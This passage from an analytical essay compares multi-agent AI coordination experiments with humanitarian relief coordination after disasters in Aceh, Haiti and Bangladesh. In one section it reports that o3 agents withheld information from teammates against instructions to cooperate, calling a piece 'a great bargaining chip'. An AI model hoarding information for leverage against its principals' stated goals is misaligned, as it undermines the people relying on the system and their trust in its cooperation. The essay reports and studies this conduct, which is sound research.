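*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports the most direct test. Ten agents worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent could ask others for pieces it lacked, send pieces it held, and submit any task for which it had all four. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could send unlimited messages without penalty, and they kept a copy of any piece they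 sent.

Every agent was told to maximise the revenue of the whole system and cooperate with the others. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so answering a request neither helped nor hurt its own score. This setup removes most of the innocent reasons for withholding information, because nothing was confidential, sending was free, and the holder could see from a request exactly who needed what.

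At best, ten agents with two tasks each at a time can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds, because each task takes one round to request the missing pieces and another to submit the finished task. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed 204, because pieces spread as the game went on and later tasks needed fewer requests.

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time to distinguish inability from unwillingness, which here means only that an agent fails to send what it holds when another agent asks for it. When software sent all the requests, the model still had to decide whether to answer them, so a poor result pointed to withholding. A poor result pointed to inability when software answered every request, because the model had only to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks.

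The table shows the percentage of the 204 achievable tasks that were completed. Its last two columns show the effect of two remedies.

| Model | No help | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
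| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It reached 95% when software answered its requests, so it could ask for pieces and submit tasks well. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It reached 86% when it only had to answer, but 26% when it had to work out what to ask for.

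The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for particular phrases. About 39% of o3's notes contained language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". In another, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could keep the information it needed. It would have kept a copy even after sending the information, so this looks at least partly like a misunderstanding of the rules. Yadav and colleagues read the notes as evidence of deliberate strategy, though they acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may rationalise its choices instead of causing them.

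Even moderate withholding can make a group fail when a task needs several pieces of information. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. If a task depends on four requests, and each independently has a 60% chance of success, all four succeed only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). This calculation overstates the harm, because agents in the game could ask again.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret, because the model may have been overwhelmed by messages rather than unwilling to share. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling because its performance fell to 17% when software sent the requests. Without automation, however, it answered 95% of requests and reached 50%, and its notes contained almost no language about withholding. An unwilling model should have done badly in both conditions. Automating the requests also raised the number of messages per completed task from about 4 to 23,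 and the agents became worse at submitting tasks that were ready. Automated messages still add to what a model has to read, so the experiment did not entirely remove the effort of sharing.

### What a clear rule and a small bonus changed

Yadav and colleagues replaced the general appeal to cooperate with an explicit protocol, under which agents were to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested, and submit a task as soon as they had the information. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised the output of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 by about 80%. They also tried an in-game bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but this was still only half of what was achievable.

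Hiding the other agents' revenues, so that an agent couldn't compare itself with them, raised o3-mini's output by 29% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Sonnet 4 may have been using the figures to follow the group's progress.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that won't share information. But GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling to share, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. This is probably because the protocol includes an instruction to answer requests, so it addresses withholding too.

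The evidence doesn't fully support either forecast. The o3 agents held back information even though they had no career or donor to worry about, which counts against the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily without a bonus, more than the second would suggest. Whether an agent shares seems to depend heavily on which model it runs on, and general ability was a poor guide. Across the eight models, the correlation between a standard capability rating and performance in the game was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to rule out a stronger relationship in either direction.

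This is much easier to fix in AI agents than in relief agencies. Changing an NGO's incentives means persuading donors to rewrite their contracts, whereas Yadav and colleagues changed an agent's behaviour with a few lines of text. But a principal can add those lines only to its own agent's instructions, so it depends on the owners of the other agents to do the same.

### Newer models and mixed teams

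The findings held when Yadav and colleagues changed the number of agents or rounds. With 20 agents, o3 reached 18% of the achievable total and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73%. With 30 rounds instead of 20, o3 rose to 25%, so it may withhold less as the game goes on. But all eight models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Every agent in a run also used the same model, so the experiment does not show how agents from different developers would interact.

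*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) also found differences between models. In its game, each agent chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Without a manager or any communication, Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek agents 64%, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents never. The Qwen agents also made 143 explicit promises about what they would contribute and broke 13% of them. But an agent gives up the tokens it contributes and keeps the information it sends, so a model that holds back tokens might still answer a question.

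Teams that combine different AI models have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six teams of three different models each. Compared with teams of identical models, all six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most did better on basic tasks and five had almost the same overall score. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of agents had to solve a maze together. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one exchange, o3 partly copied its partner's less precise way of describing the maze. This problem has more to do with finding a common format than with withholding information, and it resembles the differences in data policies and languages that divided agencies in Haiti.

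*AgentFugue* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its experiment connected up to four models from different developers through a common hub, where they could use one another's findings on long research tasks. Every model did better than it had alone, and the weaker ones gained most. The experiment shows how valuable sharing can be once a system for it exists, but not whether an agent would answer a stranger's request without such a system.

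None of these four experiments repeats the free-sharing test with agents from different developers, let alone agents whose principals have different interests. The second forecast is therefore plausible but largely untested for independently developed agents.

### Having the information and still getting it wrong

Sharing information is useful only if the recipient can use it. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing the data for a calculation equally among 2 to 100 agents. No agent could solve the problem from its own share, and every agent had to submit the complete answer.

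The 30 tasks had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect a short result from each of the others. In the middle tasks, such as calculating a running total, each agent mainly needed results from its neighbours. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a long list, any agent might need data from any other. The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. Running all 30 tasks with every combination of six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three models took 1,620 experiments.

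The agents organised themselves well. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement, without being told to. But on average, only 37% of agents submitted the right answer when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% on GPT-OSS-120B and 8% on Qwen3-Next.

To check that the problems weren't too hard in themselves, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent. On the hardest tasks, with the amount of data meant for two agents, a single agent running on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 41% for two agents with half the data each. With the data for 50 agents, a single agent succeeded 27% of the time, while a team of 50 never did. Having one team member collect everything, which had worked well for finding the largest number, made results worse on the hardest tasks because that agent had too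 much to process.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they learn. Their own classification of failures is more mixed. The most common failure, in 37% of the runs they classified, was submitting an answer too early. In one run, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. It lacked information because it had stopped asking, though no agent had refused to share. In 30% of runs, the agents reached different answers, and in one of these, 100 agents produced 12 different values for the same checksum.

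The best evidence for their conclusion comes from the remaining category. In 29% of the classified runs, the logs show that an agent received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. One submitted 619 when the answer was 620. A sharing bonus could not have prevented that error, because the agent already had the data. Helping agents obtain information may not help them use it correctly.

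The exact percentages are probably out of date, because Liu and colleagues tested only open models from 2025, and stronger ones should make fewer arithmetic mistakes. As in the free-sharing experiment, each team ran on a single model, so its members tended to communicate in the same way. Agents from different developers might find it harder to combine their results, or they might catch errors that identical agents would all miss.

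*Assessments of health services availability in humanitarian emergencies* found that organisations collected plenty of data on health facilities after the Haiti earthquake, but in different formats and measuring different things. None of their eight separate attempts to assess and map the facilities gave a comprehensive picture of emergency health services. Altay and Labonte found that, in the wider response, unwillingness to share did the most damage to coordination, while decision-makers struggled most with data that was hard to access, inconsistently formatted or stored in incompatible ways. Even if every agency had shared its files, decision-makers would still have needed someone to combine them.

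## When does coordination cost more than it saves?

Responders in Aceh tried to pool their knowledge mainly through meetings. In the first month after the tsunami, they held an average of 72 coordination meetings a week in Banda Aceh. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition remarked that, judged by the number of meetings alone, this would be the best-coordinated disaster response in history.

Heads of agencies met every morning. There was a general meeting every evening, and a government one as well, and working groups for each sector met every other day. Most of the people expected to attend were also running their own agencies' relief work. Many complained that decisions from one meeting were debated again at another because different people attended. Senior managers lost patience and sent junior staff, who couldn't commit their agencies to anything, so later meetings decided even less.

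Only 10 to 40 of more than 250 international NGOs attended coordination meetings at any one time, and they were usually the same ones. The evaluators concluded that for smaller agencies the meetings weren't worth the time. An agency with three senior staff gives up a third of them when it sends one to a meeting, while an agency with sixty gives up less than 2% and hears the same information. But when a small agency sensibly stays away, the others have to guess what it is doing.

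Reporting to headquarters took up more time. One senior UN official joked that if workers in Aceh loaded five water containers onto a truck, agency heads in New York would be discussing it two hours later and would then call to ask what colour the containers were. VIP visits could occupy managers and logistics staff for up to two weeks. Indonesia's reconstruction agency also wanted reports, but by mid-September 2005 only 128 of the 438 registered NGOs had sent one. Some had already left the country. The form was also confusing and asked for information that NGOs had already given to OCHA.

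Some coordination was clearly useful. The UN's logistics services set up an air hub near Kuala Lumpur that saved money, and NGOs could send goods to Banda Aceh free on military aircraft. In the first week, the International Organization for Migration had the only working office in the city, and about a dozen agencies used it. Agencies could benefit from these shared facilities without first agreeing on a plan.

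The evaluators had no cost-effectiveness analysis of humanitarian coordination, and one is still hard to find. ALNAP reports that relief organisations don't consistently collect the data needed for one, even for relief itself. The nearest figure is the UN's (2011) estimate that coordinating its development work cost $237 million a year, or 3% of the money available for country programmes. But development programmes run for years, so their coordination costs may be a poor guide to those of an emergency. Whether the meetings in Aceh were worth their cost therefore remains a matter of judgement.

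### How links multiply

Simple arithmetic explains why coordination gets harder as a group grows. If each of n participants keeps in touch with all the others, the number of links is

n(n − 1)/2

because each participant has n − 1 partners, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten agencies have 45 links and 300 have 44,850. If a central office passes information between the 300 agencies, they need only 300 links.

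Suppose each participant adds 1 unit of value and each link costs 0.01. The net value of the group is

n − 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2.

Each newcomer adds 1 unit of value but needs a link to everyone already there, and each link takes away 0.01 units. The 101st participant needs 100 links, which cancel the unit it adds. Net value therefore peaks at 50.5 units with about 100 participants and falls to zero at 201. With 300, the group is 148.5 units worse off than if nobody had taken part. If those 300 each needed only one link, to a central office, their net value would be 297 units.

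The best group size depends on the ratio of value to resources used. If links took a tenth of the resources, net value would peak near 1,000 participants. This is a reason to expect AI agents to work in larger groups than relief agencies can, provided that reading a message takes as few resources as sending one.

Real groups rarely use every possible link. When Yadav and colleagues doubled their free-sharing game from 10 to 20 agents, the number of possible pairs rose from 45 to 190. The o3-mini agents completed 187 tasks instead of 103, and their messages per task rose from 4.4 to 5.9. Total messages rose to about 2.4 times their earlier level, while possible pairs rose to about 4.2 times theirs, probably because each agent had a directory showing whom to ask. Output per agent still fell by about 9%.

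The example leaves out the time it takes to run a central office. If its staff spend ten minutes a week on each of 300 agencies, that adds up to 50 hours a week. Agencies also have to use the office, or it adds a link without replacing any. Many important agencies in the tsunami response ignored the UN's information centres for the first two months because they thought their own sources were better.

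### Coordinating a few closely and the rest lightly

According to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition, the 10 to 15 largest agencies usually account for about 80% of the activity and money in a relief operation. This is a general estimate, but the pattern in Aceh was similar. Regular meetings of international NGOs there might draw only six or seven of the largest, which represented perhaps 65% of the resources and projects.

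This suggests coordinating the largest agencies closely and the others lightly. If 15 agencies deal directly with one another, they have 105 links. Adding one link from each of the 300 agencies to a central office makes 405, less than 1% of the 44,850 needed to link every pair of agencies. The evaluators similarly thought that maps of who is doing what should cover the largest agencies fully, because trying to include everyone brings diminishing returns.

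But an agency's budget is a poor measure of how much others need to hear from it. A village charity may know which families are missing, yet this arrangement would leave it out. A small agency can also do a lot of damage if its work is bad. The evaluators blamed poor information sharing among NGOs mostly on those outside the large core. Light coordination therefore needs a way for small agencies to raise an alarm, and for others to find out that those agencies exist.

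Coordination was easier in the Maldives, where agencies were fewer and had offices close together. In all three countries, it improved in the second half of 2005 as NGOs with short, single projects left. This is consistent with coordination being easier among fewer agencies, but by then agencies were also giving staff longer contracts, and better systems for tracking money had come into use.

### What this predicts for AI agents

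Adding agents should help when work splits into separate parts and do harm when each part depends on the others. Workers who don't need one another's results can work at the same time and have little to discuss. When every step depends on the one before, extra workers mostly wait, but they still have to keep up with what is happening.

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, sets an upper limit on the gain. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the team is at most

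1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one worker. With p = 0.9 and five workers, this is 1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 3.6. Even an unlimited number of workers could do the job only 10 times as fast, and if p is 0.5, no team can do better than twice as fast.

The law leaves out the time that coordination takes, so it never predicts that a team will be slower than one worker. The table includes that time by assuming that every pair of workers has a link, and that each link adds 1% of the time one worker would need for the whole job. A figure below 1 means that the team is slower than one worker.

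| Workers | 90% separable, free links | 90%, costly links | 50% separable, free links | 50%, costly links | 20% separable, free links | 20%, costly links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.56 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.79 |

With this much time spent on coordination, ten workers finish sooner than one if 90% of the job can be split up. They take as long as one worker if half of it can be, and 27% longer if only a fifth can be.

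### Twenty coding tasks and up to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams worked on three coding projects, including a library of mathematical functions. Each project had 20 subtasks, and each subtask was to write one short function that had its own test.

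Each project had 20 subtasks and came in three versions, which differed in the share of subtasks that were independent of one another (p). In the most separable version, 18 were independent (p = 0.9). In the middle version, ten were independent and the other ten formed a chain in which each subtask needed the previous one (p = 0.5). In the most tightly linked version, the chain had 16 subtasks (p = 0.2).

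When software assigned the subtasks in advance, the results broadly followed the law. Teams sped up most on the separable version, where they were typically 2.19 times as fast as one agent. They barely sped up on the most tightly linked version. On separable work, the Claude teams came close to the limit, while the others fell short.

The agents did much worse when they had to choose their own subtasks. The median team's speed fell from 1.36 times that of a single agent with assigned work to 0.88 times, which means it took about 14% longer than one agent. Median test failures rose from 4 to 19, because agents overwrote one another's files or started on functions before the code they depended on was ready.

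In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same subtask in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to use three. They had a shared list of who owned each subtask, but all three acted at the same moment, when the list still showed the subtask as free. Relief agencies have the same problem when they choose disaster sites without seeing each other's choices. A shared list solves it only if each claim appears before the next agent chooses.

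Many messages achieved nothing, including 45% of replies in one run with Gemini. An idle agent kept offering to help and congratulating its teammate with messages such as "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!" A Claude agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. These messages cost money because developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. On the most tightly linked work, teams that were assigned their work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In teams that chose their own work, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

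The comparison somewhat favors the teams that were assigned work, because the software that assigned it started with information about how the subtasks depended on one another, and its planning added nothing to the team's workload. A coordinator in a disaster has to work out these dependencies while agencies are arriving. On the other hand, the figures probably overstate how well teams did when they chose their own work. These teams ran out of rounds so often that Mieczkowski and colleagues had to repeat runs 91 times, and they excluded the runs that still failed. Assigned teams needed no repeats. Choosing their own work helped teams when one agent was slow, since the others could take over unfinished work. The median wait for the slowest agent was 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when the work was assigned.

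The experiment supports the forecast about separable work. On tightly linked work, the harm to teams with assigned tasks was mostly in cost rather than time, while teams that chose their own tasks also lost time. Independently developed agents are closer to the second group because they have no common owner to assign their tasks.

### The cost of working in a pair

Coordination can hurt performance even when only two agents are involved. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse two agents do at a problem that one could solve alone. They tested 11 models from seven developers on 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and scheduling problems. They split the information in each puzzle between two copies of a model, so that neither copy had enough to solve it, and let them exchange messages until one ended the conversation. The "tax" is the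 score of one agent with all the information minus the score of the pair.

On average, pairs of agents scored about 28% lower than a single agent. The drop was 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on questions about relationships, and 15% on puzzles such as scheduling, where the answer must satisfy a set of constraints.

Sun and colleagues gave one agent both halves, still in their separate forms, to check whether merging them was the hard part. The agent kept 93% to 99% of its full score, so most of the loss came from the conversation.

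They traced the failures to four stages:

1. In grounding, an agent should state only what one of the two halves supports. One agent mixed up rows and columns on a street map and reported walls that weren't there.
2. In querying, it should ask for facts it lacks. Two agents solving a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues for seven turns, never asked each other for a specific fact, and got one of 12 entries right.
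3. In integration, the pair should write down the combined picture before answering. In one maze, two agents agreed on the first move and then ended the conversation.
4. In re-derivation, the partner should work through the answer again before accepting it. One agent drew a merged map with a wall on its own proposed route, then ended the conversation before its partner could check.

Two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage. A language model sorted the conversations, and human experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with it, though they agreed less about re-derivation.

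The remedy added four instructions to each agent's prompt, one for each stage. Agents had to give the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's answer before finishing. This recovered about 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. Without the instruction to recompute, the recovery fell to 10%. The conversations became slightly shorter, from 18 turns to 16, but the agents had 43% more text to write and read.

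These puzzles measure the losses from coordination but leave out most of its benefits. Sun and colleagues chose problems that one agent could solve if it had all the information, so a second agent could add little. After a disaster, no single agency has all the information or enough staff to reach everyone.

### Do stronger models pay less?

In the puzzle experiment, the weakest models lost about half their score when working in pairs, while GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 in a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs on the constraint puzzles.

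Sun and colleagues also paired strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1-nano. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, and a mixed pair scored 0.73, closer to the strong pair's result. This is encouraging for agents from different developers, although one of the three strong models came from the same developer as the weak one. The owner of the stronger agent would still prefer a strong partner, much as a large NGO may see little benefit in meeting small ones.

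Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and reports that more capable models often recognise a teamwork problem but still fail to deal with it properly.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, on similar computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, team and type of task. On financial analysis, where agents could research news and company filings at the same time, a team with one agent in charge scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Stronger models may also gain less from a team, because they need less help.

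In one of the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up part of the computing budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of how the work is structured. Single agents scored 35% on the financial tasks and 57% on the Minecraft ones, so both explanations predict the same result. But on a set of office tasks where single agents scored 63%, teams did between 11% worse and 6% better than single agents. If only individual ability mattered, teams should have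 lost more on the office tasks than in Minecraft.

Other experiments from 2026 also found that teams help strong agents less, but their results for weak agents differ. *TeamBench* (2026) reports that teams helped most, by 7.6 points, when a single agent scored about 0.54, and helped less when agents were weaker or stronger. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested. The agents were serving customers, who revealed what they needed a little at a time, so nobody could divide up the work in advance.

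### More agents or just more computing?

A team of agents may do better than a single agent simply because it makes more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to find out how often this explained the team's advantage. Teams had beaten a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also make several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents given several attempts or a similar budget.

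In one of the audited studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But the most common answer from five agents that never communicated was right 74.7% of the time.

The link arithmetic also explains why debate uses so many tokens. If five agents each read the other four's answers, they do 20 readings per round. Two rounds take ten calls to the model, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that they can use many more tokens than ten separate attempts. If the answer makes up half the tokens in an ordinary attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 attempts.

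These results apply mainly to agents that start with the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that talking can't give such a group new information, though it may help the agents reason. Relief agencies and independently developed agents usually know different things, so they have more reason to talk.

Specialised roles don't always help either. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), adding a planner and a critic to one working agent raised the cost by 79% and the score by 1.5 percentage points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

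There is no evidence yet for one best team size. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, and this part of the study did not measure the quality of the work. Liu and colleagues tested teams of 50 or 100 agents and found that the models mostly could not do the tasks, though much larger teams have since succeeded on projects with many separable parts.

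It may be better to decide at each stage whether a team is worth using. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes a scheduler that estimates how many tokens each group of subtasks would need if done in parallel or one after another, and picks whichever needs fewer. It also settles shared conventions before the agents start. Across nine tasks, it worked 2.2 times as fast as the coding agent Claude Code, with comparable quality. But the scheduler needs information about the whole job and authority over every agent, and nobody has that authority when the agents belong to different organisations.

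## What happens when mandates overlap or conflict?

Relief agencies rarely have authority over one another, so they use their mandates to decide who does what. This doesn't work when two agencies both have a claim to a task, when no agency has one, or when the agency that coordinates a sector is also raising money for its own work there. Knox Clarke and Campbell (2016) drew on 70 interviews and a two-day meeting of 45 specialists for *Improving Humanitarian Coordination*, and found that unclear roles can lead coordinating bodies to duplicate one another's functions, leave key activities undone and come into conflict.

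### Two agencies and one refugee crisis

In late August 2017, an army campaign in Myanmar began to drive Rohingya Muslims into Bangladesh. Nearly three quarters of a million crossed the border within three months. UNHCR normally leads the international response to a refugee crisis. But Bangladesh granted refugee status only in two registered camps, which held about 34,000 people, and called the other Rohingya "Undocumented Myanmar Nationals". In 2013 it had asked the International Organization for Migration (IOM) to coordinate help for them. So the agencies' competing claims to lead depended on what the government called the new arrivals.

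UNHCR spent the first two weeks of the Rohingya refugee emergency unsure whether it could work outside the two camps, according to *Independent evaluation of UNHCR's emergency response to the Rohingya refugees influx* (Sida, Jahan and colleagues, 2018). In mid-September a directive from the prime minister let it work throughout the area, and on 19 September it handed out its first hygiene kits, to 1,900 people. The agencies then took several months to change the reporting lines of the coordination group in Cox's Bazar, the district where the camps are. From January 2018, IOM, UNHCR and the UN's resident coordinator in Bangladesh led the response jointly. Sida and colleagues found that the three often delayed hard decisions because they couldn't agree, and that staff referred disputes to senior managers unnecessarily.

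IOM and UNHCR each managed camps holding about half the refugees, and each used its own standards and data systems. ODI's *Capacity and complementarity in the Rohingya response in Bangladesh* cites reports that the materials in a family's shelter kit depended on which agency ran the camp. The two agencies also disagreed about who would chair certain meetings.

Sida and colleagues judged that protection, which includes registering refugees and keeping them safe from violence, came later and was less thorough than it would have been if UNHCR had led. No evaluator quantified the harm from the dispute. In July 2018, 61% of women still had no access to a women's centre, down from 87% at the start of the year. The evaluators thought the complex arrangements might explain some of the uneven coverage. UNHCR did not receive a delivery of 80,000 locks until August 2018, almost a year after the crisis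 began. The dispute is a weaker explanation for that delay, because either agency could have bought locks without settling who was in charge.

The dispute did not lead to mass deaths. Mortality stayed below emergency thresholds for most of the first year. By comparison, about 10,000 Rohingya died in the camps during the 1978 exodus.

The two agencies' evaluations disagree about what should have happened, and each is close to the position of the agency that commissioned it. UNHCR's evaluation recommended making UNHCR the single lead agency. IOM's, *Real Time Evaluation Of IOM's Response To The Rohingya Crisis* (Van Brabant and Patel, 2018), counted about 15 organisations in the response at first and 135 six months later. It explained that IOM had taken the lead role at the government's request, and it recommended pragmatism because new structures don't automatically change how people behave.

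UNICEF had no claim to lead the whole response, so its evaluation is more useful here than UNHCR's. Both concluded that the months spent on reporting lines were wasted, because a standard model for refugee crises already existed. *Synthesis of Rohingya Response Evaluations of IOM, UNICEF and UNHCR* (Sida and Schenkenberg, 2019) also concluded that combining parts of the cluster system with the refugee model had been a poor decision, but Sida had led the UNHCR evaluation, so the synthesis is not fully independent of it. These findings don't show that Bangladesh would have accepted UNHCR as leader in August 2017, when it was reluctant to call the arrivals refugees.

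### Tasks that nobody owned

After the 2004 tsunami, no relief organisation took responsibility for giving the 17 military forces an overall picture of needs, so commanders with spare aircraft had no single source of information on where they would help most. In Aceh, agencies similarly concentrated on building permanent houses and neglected people in temporary housing until the problem became a "crisis", according to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition.

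The Coalition blames the housing delays on a lack of foresight, and a clearer division of labour might not have helped if nobody was planning ahead. But the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Jakarta had proposed a lead agency for each area as well as one for each sector, and the agencies didn't adopt the proposal. An area lead would at least have been accountable for everyone in its area, whatever their housing.

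The NGOs that withdrew promises of work outside their expertise may have left gaps that were harder to see. While a promise stands, the task appears to be covered, so other agencies have a reason to go elsewhere. The Coalition doesn't say how many promises NGOs withdrew or how long anyone waited as a result.

In Bangladesh, no one took effective responsibility for resolving the leadership dispute. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, where the UN and other large relief organisations agree on common policy, was formally accountable for decisions about leadership but never discussed the matter. Sida and Schenkenberg ask why UNICEF, which was worried about the arrangement, didn't request a discussion.

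Cash aid went longer without a clear lead agency. A family can spend multipurpose cash on food, rent or medicine, so it doesn't fall under any one cluster. CALP Network's *Cash coordination* page reports that 95 organisations signed a letter urging the Standing Committee to decide who should lead. *Rapid Reflection on Cash Coordination for the Ukraine Response* dates the committee's model to March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The model makes OCHA accountable for coordinating cash in most emergencies and UNHCR in refugee crises, according to CALP Network's *The State of the World's Cash 2023* (2023).

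### Coordinators with programmes of their own

Agencies in Ukraine still disagreed about cash under the new model. The World Food Programme (WFP) wanted a single transfer that families could use for many needs, and other agencies had different views. WFP led important clusters there and supplied a tool for finding overlaps in cash aid, but it also ran a very large aid programme of its own. WFP (2025) reports in its evaluation summary that it acted independently on multipurpose cash, which led partners to question its commitment to the model.

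WFP's evaluators thought there were strong arguments for the single transfer, but they called the episode a missed opportunity for the agencies to align their plans. They gave no figure for delay or cost. They also found that some areas had received too much food aid. The cash dispute probably wasn't the cause, since the evaluators attributed the excess to weak coordination with the government and to new food providers outside the system.

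A lot of money depends on such decisions. Relief organisations planned to deliver $1.07 billion as cash and vouchers in Ukraine in 2025, 39% of the total they were seeking, according to Humanitarian Action's *Multipurpose cash and cash and voucher assistance overview*. By then OCHA was chairing the cash group jointly with ACTED, an international NGO, and the Ukrainian Red Cross. Unlike OCHA, both partners have aid programmes of their own to protect.

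In Bangladesh, IOM and UNHCR together accounted for 38% of the $950.8 million that agencies requested for 2018. One person told ODI that the largest UN agencies were increasingly monopolising the response because OCHA had no prominent role. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that either agency steered money towards itself. According to Sida and Schenkenberg, a more ordinary problem is that agencies judge their local heads mainly on the agency's own results. A manager who gives up a project to improve the overall response may get no credit for it.

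Letting agencies that run programmes coordinate also makes sense, because they have staff on the spot who know the work. UNHCR's evaluators wanted UNHCR to lead the whole response but thought that, where possible, the agencies and NGOs with the best technical knowledge should keep leading their sectors. After the tsunami, however, some large NGOs complained that the UN agencies leading sectors were inflexible about methods.

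### When overlap helps

A second agency can step in when the first can't act. In August 2017, IOM was already working outside the registered camps while UNHCR was unsure whether it could work there. If UNHCR alone had been allowed to help refugees, those outside the camps might have had to wait for the prime minister's directive.

The two agencies also had different strengths. UNHCR persuaded the government to issue identity cards that promised protection from forced return. With IOM, it commissioned a map of flood and landslide risks that convinced officials to act before the monsoon. By the time the evaluators finished, only one person had died as a direct result of flooding or landslides. Rival agencies can evidently cooperate on a well-defined job even while they dispute who is in charge.

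Overlapping mandates can provide a fallback, but it helps only if an agency uses it. UNICEF knew that protection for refugees in Bangladesh was poor, yet its evaluation found that the agency had done too little to make up for the early gaps. IOM and UNHCR could have used their separate data to find each other's mistakes, but they didn't share it.

Simple probability shows how overlap can backfire. Suppose a task has one owner, who does it 90% of the time, so it goes undone 10% of the time. If two agencies share it and each independently acts with probability q, it goes undone with probability

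(1 − q)²

If two agencies each act independently with probability q, the chance that neither acts is below 10% only if q is greater than 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68. If each agency's chance of acting falls to 60% because it expects the other to do the job, the task goes undone 16% of the time, and both agencies do it 36% of the time. The second agency is much more useful if it can see whether the first has acted. If each is 90% reliable and the second acts only when the first has failed, the task goes undone 1% of the time, and the agencies never duplicate it.

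### What this predicts for AI agents

The forecast is that AI agents will take conflicting actions even when each correctly follows its own principal's instructions, and that tasks that no agent's instructions cover will go undone.

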